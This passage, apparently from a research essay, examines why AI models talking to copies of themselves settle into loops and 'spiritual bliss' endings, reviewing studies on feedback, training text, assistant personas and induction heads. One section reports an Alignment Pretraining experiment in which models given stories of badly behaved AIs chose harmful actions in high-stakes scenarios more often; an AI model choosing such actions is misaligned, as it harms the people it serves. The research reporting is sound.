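If each chain starts where the previous one ended, the equation above applies with s in place of g and I in place of c. The values approach I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the position of the attractor, and they call 1 − s its strength. With I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, for example, the strength is 0.6, and a text that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, then 0.436, then 0.474, and approaches 0.5. Each of these steps covers 50 rewrites, so even a moderate strength can mean a weak pull per rewrite. If the pull is constant, a slope of 0.5 over 50 rewrites corresponds to a gain of about 0.986 per rewrite.

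The slope was between -1 and 1 in every combination, so every combination has an attractor in this sense. But the method can't rule out runaway growth, because a gain above 1 can also produce a slope in that range. In the example with g = 1.05, every chain that starts between 0 and 1 reaches the ceiling long before step 50. The fitted slope is then 0, which by this method means an attractor of maximum strength. If the starting points were on both sides of a tipping point, the chains would end in two groups. Positivity did split into two peaks for both Llama 3 models. A gain above 1 would produce such a split, but a sentiment score that saturates on long texts could too.

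The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the slopes themselves:

- "Continue" pulled texts to their attractor more strongly than "take inspiration", which in turn pulled more strongly than "rephrase". This fits Anthropic's finding that a task usually keeps Claude out of the blissful state.
- The two looser instructions also led to more positive texts than rephrasing did.
- GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The loop was the same, so the direction came from the model.
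- Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Testing single replies would have picked the wrong model.

Perez and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, and found attractors in both versions. Post-training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. This is fairly direct evidence that training sets both numbers in the equation, the attractor's position and the strength of its pull. However, it covers only four crude scores in a chain where each step depends only on the latest text, and texts can settle at a stable average length without reaching a shared endpoint.

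#### Why paraphrases go back and forth

The paraphrase cycles described earlier probably have two steps because of the instruction. A paraphrase has to differ from the text it paraphrases. The version before that text is a valid paraphrase, and its wording already has a high probability under the model, so the model easily returns to it. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the model the last two versions and requiring a text that differed from both. The cycle then had three steps. They also found two-step cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth. A conversation has no rule that each message must differ from the last, so there's no reason to expect the same alternation there.

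Their other measurements also show the amplification. Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, fell from round to round until it levelled off. Alternative paraphrases drawn at the same step also became more alike. Each output made the next one easier to predict, as must happen if the feedback explanation is correct. The perplexity that Llama3-8B assigned to paraphrases written by other models fell too, so the wording drifted towards text to which several models assign high probability.

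Small disturbances had little effect on the cycle score. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered it only from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. A text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32 on the same scale, so even the texts with swapped words stayed close to the version from two rounds earlier.

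The set-up exaggerates these effects. At each step, the model wrote ten paraphrases and the program passed on the most probable one. This filter, which ordinary conversations lack, steers the chain towards the wording the model is most likely to produce. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle.

#### The wording of the instruction

Whether a loop settles can depend on the prompt. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model repeatedly transformed its own output. With one kind of prompt, the texts stayed within a bounded region and converged on a dense part of it. With another kind, they kept drifting in meaning and formed no lasting clusters. How strongly a loop amplifies small tendencies therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

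This result seems to conflict with the telephone game, where looser instructions produced stronger attraction, because the two studies measure different things. A chain of stories can keep changing subject while its tone settles, and a score for toxicity or positivity would measure only the tone.

### Three models talking for a thousand rounds

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about feedback. They argue that models in a closed loop narrow what they talk about even while their vocabulary keeps growing, and that none of the remedies the team tried reliably prevents this.

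In the main experiment, three instances of one model shared a conversation. The prompt told each instance that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever it liked. Each instance saw the recent messages plus older ones that the program retrieved from a memory store. There were 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

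They cut every run into blocks of 10 rounds and turned each block into a vector e that represents its meaning. The distance between two blocks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The main measures are:

- Within-run diversity, 1 − cos(e_t, e₁): how far block t is from the first block of the same run.
- Cross-run diversity: the average distance between blocks with the same number in separate runs of the same set-up.
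- The Vendi score: roughly, how many different meanings a sample of text contains, divided by the number of pieces in the sample.

Over the last 500 rounds, the blocks' average distance from the first block was only 0.192. The distance grew early on and then flattened out, with no detectable trend in the second half. The Vendi score fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. The change was clearer in a separate analysis that only counted words, where the effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Some narrowing seems to happen, but its size depends a lot on the measure.

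Kong and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each run:

D(t) = d∞ · (1 − e^(−γ(t−1)))

D(t) is the distance from the first round, d∞ is the level at which it flattens, and γ sets how fast it gets there. The curve predicted the distance over the last 50 rounds with an average error of 0.060. It has the same shape as the g = 0.9 column in the table above, where e^(−γ) corresponds to the gain. The tendency in these runs appears to level off rather than grow without limit.

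#### The comparison with Reddit

They compared the models with people on Reddit to give the distances a baseline. For six questions from r/AskReddit, they took 20,000 tokens of human comments and 20,000 tokens of model conversation about the same question. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. The Vendi scores differed more, at 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. Many commenters answer the original question and ignore each other, which is bound to produce variety. But adjusting for the number of contributors only reduced the difference in distance from 0.140 to 0.126.

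A larger comparison of 2,000 threads shows why this isn't good evidence for feedback. By the second message, the distance from the first message was already 0.690 for people but only 0.283 for models. By message 92, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. Model messages resembled each other from the beginning, so most of the gap was there before any feedback loop had time to operate, and it narrowed as the conversations went on.

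Within the matched conversations, the Vendi score rose by 0.025 for people and fell by 0.015 for models, which does support narrowing over time. That difference is statistically clear but much smaller than the headline gap.

#### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversation varied

They then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Some of the effects on within-run diversity were:

| Change | Model | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
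|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 instead of 0.9 | Phi-4 | −0.145 | 0.006 |
| A different program for running the conversation (AutoGen) | Phi-4 | +0.200 | 0.062 |
| Strict instructions not to repeat topics or formats | GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated text in the prompt every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.052 | 0.26 |
| Internal steering against sycophancy | Llama 3 8B | +0.022 | 0.41 |
| Three different models instead of three copies | Mixed | −0.011 | 0.65 |

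None of the 13 produced a reliable increase. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for moving away from earlier text came closest. It made separate runs differ more from each other, but only because each ended up producing a different kind of gibberish.

Real increases could have gone undetected, however, because each condition had three runs per model, enough to distinguish only large effects from noise. The estimated effect of changing the program was large enough to more than double Phi-4's diversity, but it still missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The same change had a smaller effect or none on other models. The results rule out an easy fix that works everywhere, but instructions and set-up may still have some effect.

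Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, while its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At temperature 2 the models wrote a jumble of code fragments, stray words and several alphabets, in Phi-4's case by round 2. One page of gibberish has about the same meaning as another, so the measured distances between them shrink. The drop therefore doesn't show that randomness itself makes conversations converge. Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that higher temperature generally reduces diversity, and they found the most movement at moderate temperatures.

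The steering experiment tests whether sycophancy is one source of the gain. If models drift because they go along with whatever their partner wrote, making them less agreeable should reduce the drift. The intervention cut Llama's preference for answers that match the user's stance by 58%, but the conversations stayed as narrow as before. The steering was crude, though. When asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model answered no and added that the statement was not open to disagreement. The unchanged narrowness makes sycophancy less likely as the main cause in that one small model.

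In the same study, a single instance with no partner continued from its own earlier messages. Its distance from the start rose and flattened in much the same way. For Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, separate runs ended up more alike than they did with three instances. A model's own text in its context is therefore enough to produce this kind of levelling off, without a second model that mirrors it. This agrees with the informal "hi" test on Claude.

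### Staying put and being drawn in

Kong and colleagues conclude that the narrowing may come from text generation itself, as each output feeds into the next. They suspect attention heads that copy earlier text produce the effect. They call this only a candidate mechanism, but the word "collapse" still overstates what the experiments show.

All 15 main runs began with the same prompt. If each conversation stayed near its opening, it would have a low distance from its first block and from the other conversations, even without an attractor. An attractor would bring conversations with different openings together. The study did use other prompts, including one that restricted the models to history before 1900, but the cross-run measure only compares runs that share a prompt, so it can't be used to check whether runs with different prompts ended up closer together than they started.

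The unrelated passages come closer to testing the other half of the definition, whether a conversation returns after a disturbance. The runs did return to their usual range each time. But the program added the passages only to the prompt and never stored them in memory. Once the passages were gone, the models were reading almost the same history as before, so the runs would be expected to return.

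There is also no sign of an endpoint common to all models. A classifier trained on short runs correctly identified which of the five models had written a round 97.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 93.0% in the first 200 rounds to 99.0% in the last 200, but it should have fallen if the models were approaching a shared endpoint. All four models tested for the direction of drift shifted from statements towards questions, but they moved in opposite directions on several other dimensions.

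The argument that post-training isn't responsible rests partly on two "uncensored" models, Cydonia and Noromaid. These are community fine-tunes for role-play and creative writing that refuse fewer requests. They were still trained on example conversations, so they don't show what a model does without that training. Base models haven't had it, so those in the telephone game and in the study by Maiti and colleagues are better evidence that some form of settling exists before post-training.

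Their strongest evidence for feedback is a less prominent test that uses the compression program gzip. Gzip saves space by spotting repeated material, so a block of text shrinks more when it has more in common with the transcript placed before it. Late blocks shrank more than early ones. The run's own history also helped more than the history of another run of the same model, or the same history in shuffled order, and this advantage grew over the conversation. The effect was small but consistent. A model that simply always writes the same way would not produce it, because another run's transcript would help just as much.

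*Claude Finds God* contains some informal evidence that conversations with different openings drift to the same end. Bowman had seen online transcripts from the "infinite backrooms", in which copies of Claude produced apocalyptic prophecy in the style of a computer terminal. He wrote prompts meant to produce the same thing, but got almost none of it and mostly saw blissful conversations instead. He added that a prompt can steer the copies elsewhere, but that if they are just told to discuss some topic, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move on to bliss. This is one researcher's recollection, without counts, but it covers a range of openings, which the 1,000-round runs did not test.

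### Why the conversations go quiet

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, noticed a problem with Alexander's explanation. If each copy picks up what the other wrote and exaggerates it, the conversation should become more and more manic, but instead it winds down. Bowman described many turns of nothing, followed by something like a single candle emoji. The pictures in Alexander's analogy, by contrast, only get more extreme.

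Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, and that it fails earlier in the conversation too. If talk of consciousness were the only thing growing, the copies should just become more philosophical. Instead, he saw them move through phases of ordinary discussion, speculation, manic bliss and finally calm. This describes the conversations more accurately but doesn't explain what causes the changes.

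One possible reply is that the tendency to wrap up is what grows. Copies that Anthropic allowed to leave usually did so before the emoji and the silence, whereas the fixed-length runs continued after both copies had said goodbye. A natural answer to a farewell is a shorter one, and repeated shortening eventually leaves a single symbol or an empty message. On this view, silence is the strongest form of the tendency to wrap up, and Collier's objection is wrong about which tendency is growing. This doesn't explain why Opus 4's farewells turned spiritual along the way, when later Claude models wave or send a thumbs-up.

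Another reply is that several tendencies grow at different speeds. Suppose excitement has the same values as before, c = 0.02 and g = 1.05, while the tendency to fall quiet starts from a much smaller lean, c = 0.001, but has a higher gain, g = 1.25. At turn 10, excitement is at 0.25 and quiet at 0.03. At turn 20, excitement is at 0.66 and quiet at 0.34. By turn 25, quiet has overtaken excitement and reached the ceiling. The transcript would show a manic phase giving way to calm, even though the rule never changed.

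Both replies share the weakness that we chose the tendencies after seeing the ending. By adjusting the two leans and two gains, we can make the equation produce almost any order of phases. It would become a real explanation if someone estimated these four numbers from short exchanges and used them to predict the turn at which a new conversation goes quiet.

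## Training text as the source of the shared endpoint

Feedback can only amplify a tendency that already exists, and that tendency could come from the text a model learned from. A training corpus could shape an endpoint in four ways. Documents often repeat phrases, so a model learns to expect repetition. Some kinds of writing regularly follow others, as goodbyes follow thanks. Stories and articles about AI give a model examples to draw on when it plays an AI. Finally, developers collect much of the same web text, which could lead separate models to the same endpoint.

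### Repetition

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repetitive training text produces repetitive models. Its main measure is the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat sat and the cat slept" has six pairs, five of them distinct, so it scores 1 − 5/6, or about 17%.

They sorted the documents in each of five datasets by this score and split them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

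Sorting documents this way changes more than repetition, because repetitive documents probably also differ from the rest in subject and style. So they ran a second experiment in which the documents stayed the same. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention heads, which forced it to predict the next word without relying on them. On a set of Wikipedia articles, this had a large effect:

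| Text | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|
| Output after ordinary training | 47.05% |
| Output after training with random words hidden | 38.33% |
| Output after training with repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% |
| Human text | 3.56% |

Legal documents and web pages gave the same pattern. The model did become worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 22.0 to 28.3.

This is good evidence that models pick up looping from repetition in their training text. However, the intervention acted on attention, so it doesn't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the architecture. Another comparison in the paper is less clear-cut than presented. It used ScaleGrad, an older training method that penalises words that have already appeared in the passage. Limiting the penalty to repeated words reduced repetition in the output to 17.53%, but applying it to the same number of randomly chosen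 words still reduced it to 22.97%, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on targeting repetition.

The text used in later training stages also affects how much a model repeats itself. Llama 2 7B's output had a repetition rate of 47.79% before further training. The rate fell to 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition (5.54%), but rose to 54.10% when the model was trained instead on instructions built from Wikipedia articles, which had more repetition (10.31%). The two sets differ in other ways, but the result may help explain why chat assistants rarely get stuck repeating themselves in ordinary use.

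To see what the models learn from repetition, Li and colleagues sorted 300 repeated word pairs by function. Almost half were grammatical, like "of the". About a quarter related to the text's subject, and the rest were stock expressions like "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made the model noticeably less likely to predict the subject words, but made no difference to the other two kinds. The models had learned that a text's subject words recur. In a conversation, each mention of "consciousness" would then make the next one more likely, which is one possible source of the gain.

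Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained without credit for any token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier match in the same passage. Those tokens made up 31.7% of the corpus (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion). Many of them must be grammatical pairs that a model could predict without copying, so the pressure to copy is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

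A cleaner way to vary repetition is to add it to otherwise normal text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) copies passages of about 64 tokens to later points in the same document and leaves the training objective unchanged. The aim was to improve models' recall of earlier text, but the same method would suit a study of loops.

A learned tendency to repeat could explain why the two base models in the study by Maiti and colleagues got stuck listing errands. It doesn't explain what a conversation gets stuck on, since a model that has learned to repeat could repeat anything. Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which is particularly prone to loops, and examined only the next 128 tokens.

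### Genre

Two polite strangers with nothing to do will greet each other, find something to agree on, exchange thanks and say goodbye. Letters, emails and forum threads contain many exchanges like this. Once one step is in the context, a model trained on such text should assign a high probability to the next step.

Explaining the spiritual part requires a more specific genre of training text. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card saying that the copies almost never mention supernatural beings but often touch on themes from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions in a non-religious way. This resembles popular writing about meditation, where gratitude, oneness and silence go together and a nearly empty line is a fitting ending.

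Training text could explain almost any ending, because almost any ending belongs to some genre. If the copies had ended up quarrelling, we could have pointed to comment sections. Counting passages in a training corpus could test the explanation. The useful counts would be how often friendly, aimless exchanges turn contemplative and how often contemplative writing turns back into chat, not the share of pages about meditation.

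Suppose a chatty conversation has a 2% chance of turning contemplative at each turn, and a contemplative one has a 1% chance of turning back. In the long run, the conversation will be contemplative two thirds of the time (0.02/(0.02 + 0.01)). A conversation that starts as chat has about a 40% chance of being contemplative after 30 turns. If the chance of turning back is 20% instead, the long-run share is only 9%. A rare genre can therefore become an endpoint if text in that genre seldom shifts to another.

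Contemplation would also have to be more common in the counts than the other directions a friendly chat could take, such as jokes or plans to meet. The counts should come from text written before May 2025, when Anthropic's report drew attention to these conversations, because later text might include some of the conversations the counts are supposed to explain.

In human writing, goodbyes usually come at the end of the document, so the training text contains few examples of what follows a tenth goodbye. If a program keeps prompting the models for messages after that point, they may follow simpler patterns, such as copying the previous message.

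Even favourable counts wouldn't explain why the blissful ending disappeared with Anthropic's 4.5 generation, since letters and meditation guides were still on the web. Genre can supply possible endings, but something else must affect which one a model reaches.

### Character

The blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that the assistant is a character with very little content. A base model predicts text partly by working out what kind of author is writing. To make the first assistants, developers had the model predict the words of a helpful AI, but no such AI existed yet to provide real examples. The system prompt and the training to be helpful, honest and harmless constrained the character only lightly, so the model had to fill in the rest from other text. As people wrote about real chatbots, their descriptions entered the training data of the next models.

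Anthropic has since described a similar view, which it calls the "persona selection model", and credits nostalgebraist, among others, for the idea. On this view, the model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves.

*The bliss attractor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises nostalgebraist's explanation of the spiritual endings as the claim that Claude is built around a void and spirituality is an attempt to describe it. This isn't specific enough to explain the transcripts, because if every assistant starts from the same void, every assistant should turn spiritual.

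In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander argues more specifically that training a model to show one trait makes it simulate the sort of character who has that trait, including that character's other traits. For example, Claude says it has no gender but, when pressed, says it feels more female than male, even though Anthropic gave it a male name. Alexander attributes this to the stereotype of the helpful secretary. He thinks Claude's strong concern for animals has a similar origin. Anthropic presumably wanted a friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious assistant, and in his view the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie".

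The main objection is that both explanations came after the result. Nurses, librarians and primary school teachers can also be kind and curious, and nobody had publicly predicted that Claude would act like a hippie. Alexander says he predicted the gender result years earlier, which supports his general idea. But he also argues that training for helpfulness should make a model warmer towards Christianity, because it associates Christians with being helpful. In the transcripts, the models lean towards Buddhism instead. He could reply that open-mindedness outweighs this effect, but he would again be explaining the result after seeing it.

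*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, another forum post, shows how easy it is to fit an explanation to the endpoint. It suggests that each turn might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" fits all four descriptions, and none of these changes requires the model to have a hippie-like persona.

Measuring a model's character before it starts a conversation would be a fairer test. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) come close to this in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, where they gave eight models from six developers a survey of 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge and reality. On one question, all eight endorsed a highest state of consciousness that transcends the ego, which looks like the slight spiritual lean that Alexander describes. But two of the eight, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3,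 mostly stayed out of the spiritual phases when they talked to copies of themselves, so the lean measured by this question doesn't predict which models end in bliss.

Their other questionnaire gives an even less hippie-like picture. The models' average was below the human average on all four of its scales, and the gap was largest on the one that measures whether respondents see the world as alive and intentional or mechanical and indifferent. But the questionnaires were designed for people, and a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it writes 20 turns into a conversation.

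#### Adding and removing text about AI

If text about AI fills in the assistant's character, changing that text should change the assistant. Commenting on nostalgebraist's essay *the void*, evhub agreed with almost all of it but doubted that discussing possible future alignment problems affects models much. Another commenter suggested that such text mainly affects which character a model ends up with, because many different characters would behave well during training.

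Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to replace most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of non-human minds such as HAL 9000, with other text. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

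They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The base models chose the bad action this often:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
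| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence that pretraining text affects how a model plays an assistant. It also partly supports evhub, because adding text about badly behaved AIs had only a small effect, and none on scenarios the documents didn't cover. The much larger effect of the blocklist doesn't refute him, since it removed fiction and ordinary discussion of AI as well as writing about alignment.

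The differences partly survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from stories of well-behaved AIs. But the model that had learned from stories of badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If something similar applies to conversations, more spiritual text in the corpus could lead to either more or less bliss in the finished assistant.

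The error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt but not across repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Overlap between corpora

A corpus shapes the model trained on it, so if different developers use much the same text, their models could turn out alike.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this in single replies. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real user queries, had 25 models answer each one 50 times, and compared the answers as vectors. The average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their adverts for iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues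 do not identify the cause, but they list pretraining data, alignment training and contamination with model-written text among the possible causes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests make a poor baseline, because two answers to one request share a topic and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. They measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed clearly different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, near the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain the whole effect.

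The best-known example also holds up, though in a different form. Jiang and colleagues reported that when models write a metaphor about time, their answers fall into two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and the weaver in only 13.6%. In the answers Jiang's team had collected from 43 open models, they found the river in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%. The two sets of models don't overlap, so their agreement on the river is impressive. But comparing time to a river is also a cliché among people, and neither team collected human answers, so we can't tell whether models are unusually alike or just repeat what people usually write.

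Neither study tests conversations, and similar first replies don't have to lead to similar endings. Models became easier to tell apart over time in both Ko and Geiping's debates and the 1,000-round runs by Kong and colleagues. Shared training text could therefore give models a common starting point while something else leads them to different endpoints.

#### Model-written text

Newer corpora also contain text that models wrote, which gives models another way to pick up each other's habits. The synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, for example, came from six models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. If several of the models that write such documents share a habit, any model trained on the documents could pick it up.

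Transcripts of model conversations are also online. In one on the website *Infinite Backrooms*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 talk for 67 turns, say goodbye several times and settle into "peaceful silence" with turtle emoji. In one of Anthropic's runs with the later Claude Mythos Preview, a drawn-out goodbye also ended with a turtle. Training on such transcripts could explain the similarity, but so could a habit that Claude models share for other reasons.

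The timing counts against contamination as an explanation for Claude's blissful ending. Coverage of Anthropic's 2025 report can't have caused the behaviour the report described. Once that coverage and the transcripts were online, contamination should have made later Claude models more blissful, but in Anthropic's tests they became less so. Anthropic may have filtered out the transcripts or trained against the behaviour, so this decline doesn't rule out contamination in other developers' models.

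### Similar text, different endpoints

If the corpus explanation is right, models with the same architecture and training procedure but different training text should reach different endpoints, and those differences should reflect differences in the text. Models that differ only in architecture should reach roughly the same endpoint.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that models trained on similar text reach different endpoints. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran 60-message self-play conversations with seven models, using the same open-ended prompt and the opening "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached a spiritual or symbolic phase within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

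The four models that reached the spiritual ending came from four developers, so it isn't peculiar to Claude. This weakens Alexander's explanation, unless the other companies also gave their models a hippie-like character. Shared training text explains the result better, as does the presence of text by one developer's models in another's training data. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself and doesn't depend on a particular model. But three models had the same kind of dialogue and mostly didn't reach that ending, so the model must matter too.

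The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no blissful endings from the 4.5 generation onwards. However, the prompts were different, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues use a broad definition that includes "symbolic compression", which might cover ordinary exchanges of emoji. Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases for all the conversations, including its own.

The contrast between Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 is the hardest one for the corpus explanation to account for. The same company released both in the same generation, so they probably learned from much of the same text, yet in the same set-up one reached the spiritual phases and the other mostly didn't. A shared corpus can't explain that difference, though model size or post-training might.

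Llama 3.1 70B shows how much post-training can change a model's answers. Its base version scored within or close to the human range on the questionnaire about the world. The post-trained version, built on the same pretraining, rated the world as significantly less good, less safe and less alive. Post-training also uses text, in the form of example answers, so the corpus explanation could be broadened to include it, but it would then no longer be about the web text that models share.

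A defender could also say that no two corpora are identical and that conversations amplify small differences. But then the endpoints would depend on text that the models don't have in common, which is hard to check because most developers don't publish their corpora. Tice and colleagues' models avoid this problem because the researchers published the training data and know what they changed. However, they tested the models on choices between two actions, not in conversation.

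## Attention that copies and favours certain positions

A transformer that has learned to repeat itself does so through its attention heads, which carry information from earlier words into the next prediction. Nearly all current language models have attention heads, so they could explain habits that models from different companies share.

### What an attention head computes

A head starts with one vector for each token in the context, which represents what the earlier layers have worked out about that token. It multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Then it computes

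softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The ᵀ swaps K's rows and columns, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A high dot product means a good match. d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and dividing by its square root stops vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores. Softmax, the operation from the sampling formula with the temperature at 1, turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values. The model multiplies this average by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's own vector, and the next layer starts from the sum.

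For example, suppose a token has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and three earlier tokens have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). This example leaves out the weight that a token can also give to itself.

1. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0.
2. Here d = 4, so we divide by 2 and get 2, 1 and 0.
3. Softmax raises e to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by their sum, 11.11. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
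4. If the values are (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 0), the average is (6.7, 2.4, 0.9, 0), mostly information from the first token.

Attention weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. In a long conversation, thousands of tokens share that total.

### Copying with induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism combines two heads in different layers. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey of attention methods, credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues. Suppose the words "peaceful silence" occurred earlier in a conversation, and the model has just produced "peaceful" again:

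1. When the model processed the first "silence", a head in an early layer gave most of its weight to the token just before it. This added information to the vector for "silence" that amounts to "the previous token was 'peaceful'".
2. At the second "peaceful", the induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys carrying exactly that information.
3. The first "silence" has such a key, so it gets a large weight.
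4. Its value raises the score of "silence" as the next token.

If sampling then draws "silence", the context contains the phrase twice, and the next "peaceful" will have two places to copy from.

To illustrate how this builds up with invented numbers, suppose a matching token scores 4 and every other token scores 0, so one match counts as much as 55 other tokens (e⁴ ≈ 55). The context starts with 500 tokens, one of which matches. Each repetition of a 20-token sentence adds one match and 19 other tokens.

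| Matching places | Share of the head's weight on them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 45% |

The share levels off at 74% because every repetition also brings in tokens that don't match. It would level off at 93% with a five-token sentence. If real heads behave like this, short messages should produce tighter loops than long ones, which fits the one-line goodbyes that end many conversations. Copying is one possible source of a high gain.

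But more attention to a repeated word doesn't always make the word more likely. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured how likely models were to predict a word at some distance from a block of text that repeated it. In three of four models, the total attention weight on the block in the last layer kept growing with the number of repeats, but the word's probability rose and then fell. In the fourth model, ModernBERT-large, the word had a probability of 0.26 after 30 repeats, 0.29 after the researchers cut the block to three repeats, and 0.001 after they deleted it, so three repeats made the word about as likely as 30 did. A loop may behave differently, since the next copy comes directly after the last one.

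For induction heads to attend to a repeated item, the words around it also have to match. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined sentences that list the same country twice. Induction heads in Llama 2 7B gave noticeable weight to the repeated country when the wording around it matched, but not in the control sentences.

There is causal evidence that induction heads help models continue patterns. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small number of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. This test, called an ablation, shows that the heads matter for completing a pattern supplied in the prompt, but not that they cause a model to fall into a loop by itself.

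### What keeps a loop going

An induction head can't copy a sentence that has occurred only once unless something makes the model start that sentence again. Induction heads therefore better explain how a loop continues than how it starts.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared these two stages. They had Pythia-1.4B continue the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences with greedy decoding, and it fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then gave the model prompts that already contained the looping passage twice, and it continued them with the same loop. The output was the same in both conditions, but only in the first had the loop arisen by itself.

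For each head, they estimated how strongly its output favoured the next token in the loop over the likeliest token that would break it. A positive score means that the head favours the loop. The results differed between the two conditions:

- Two heads, the fourth in layer 4 and the ninth in layer 9, contributed in both. In the spontaneous loops they became active abruptly at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy.
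- The twelfth head in layer 8 scored about 0.15 in the spontaneous loops, but its score was negative when the prompt supplied the repetition.
- The second head in layer 10 showed the opposite pattern. It scored about 0.15 with the supplied repetition and never exceeded 0.05 in the spontaneous loops.

In the spontaneous loops, most of the other heads also favoured repetition a little. With the supplied repetition, most were close to neutral and a few worked against the loop, with scores as low as −0.18. The model also gave the tokens of a spontaneous loop a high probability from the first cycle, while for a supplied loop the probability started low and climbed.

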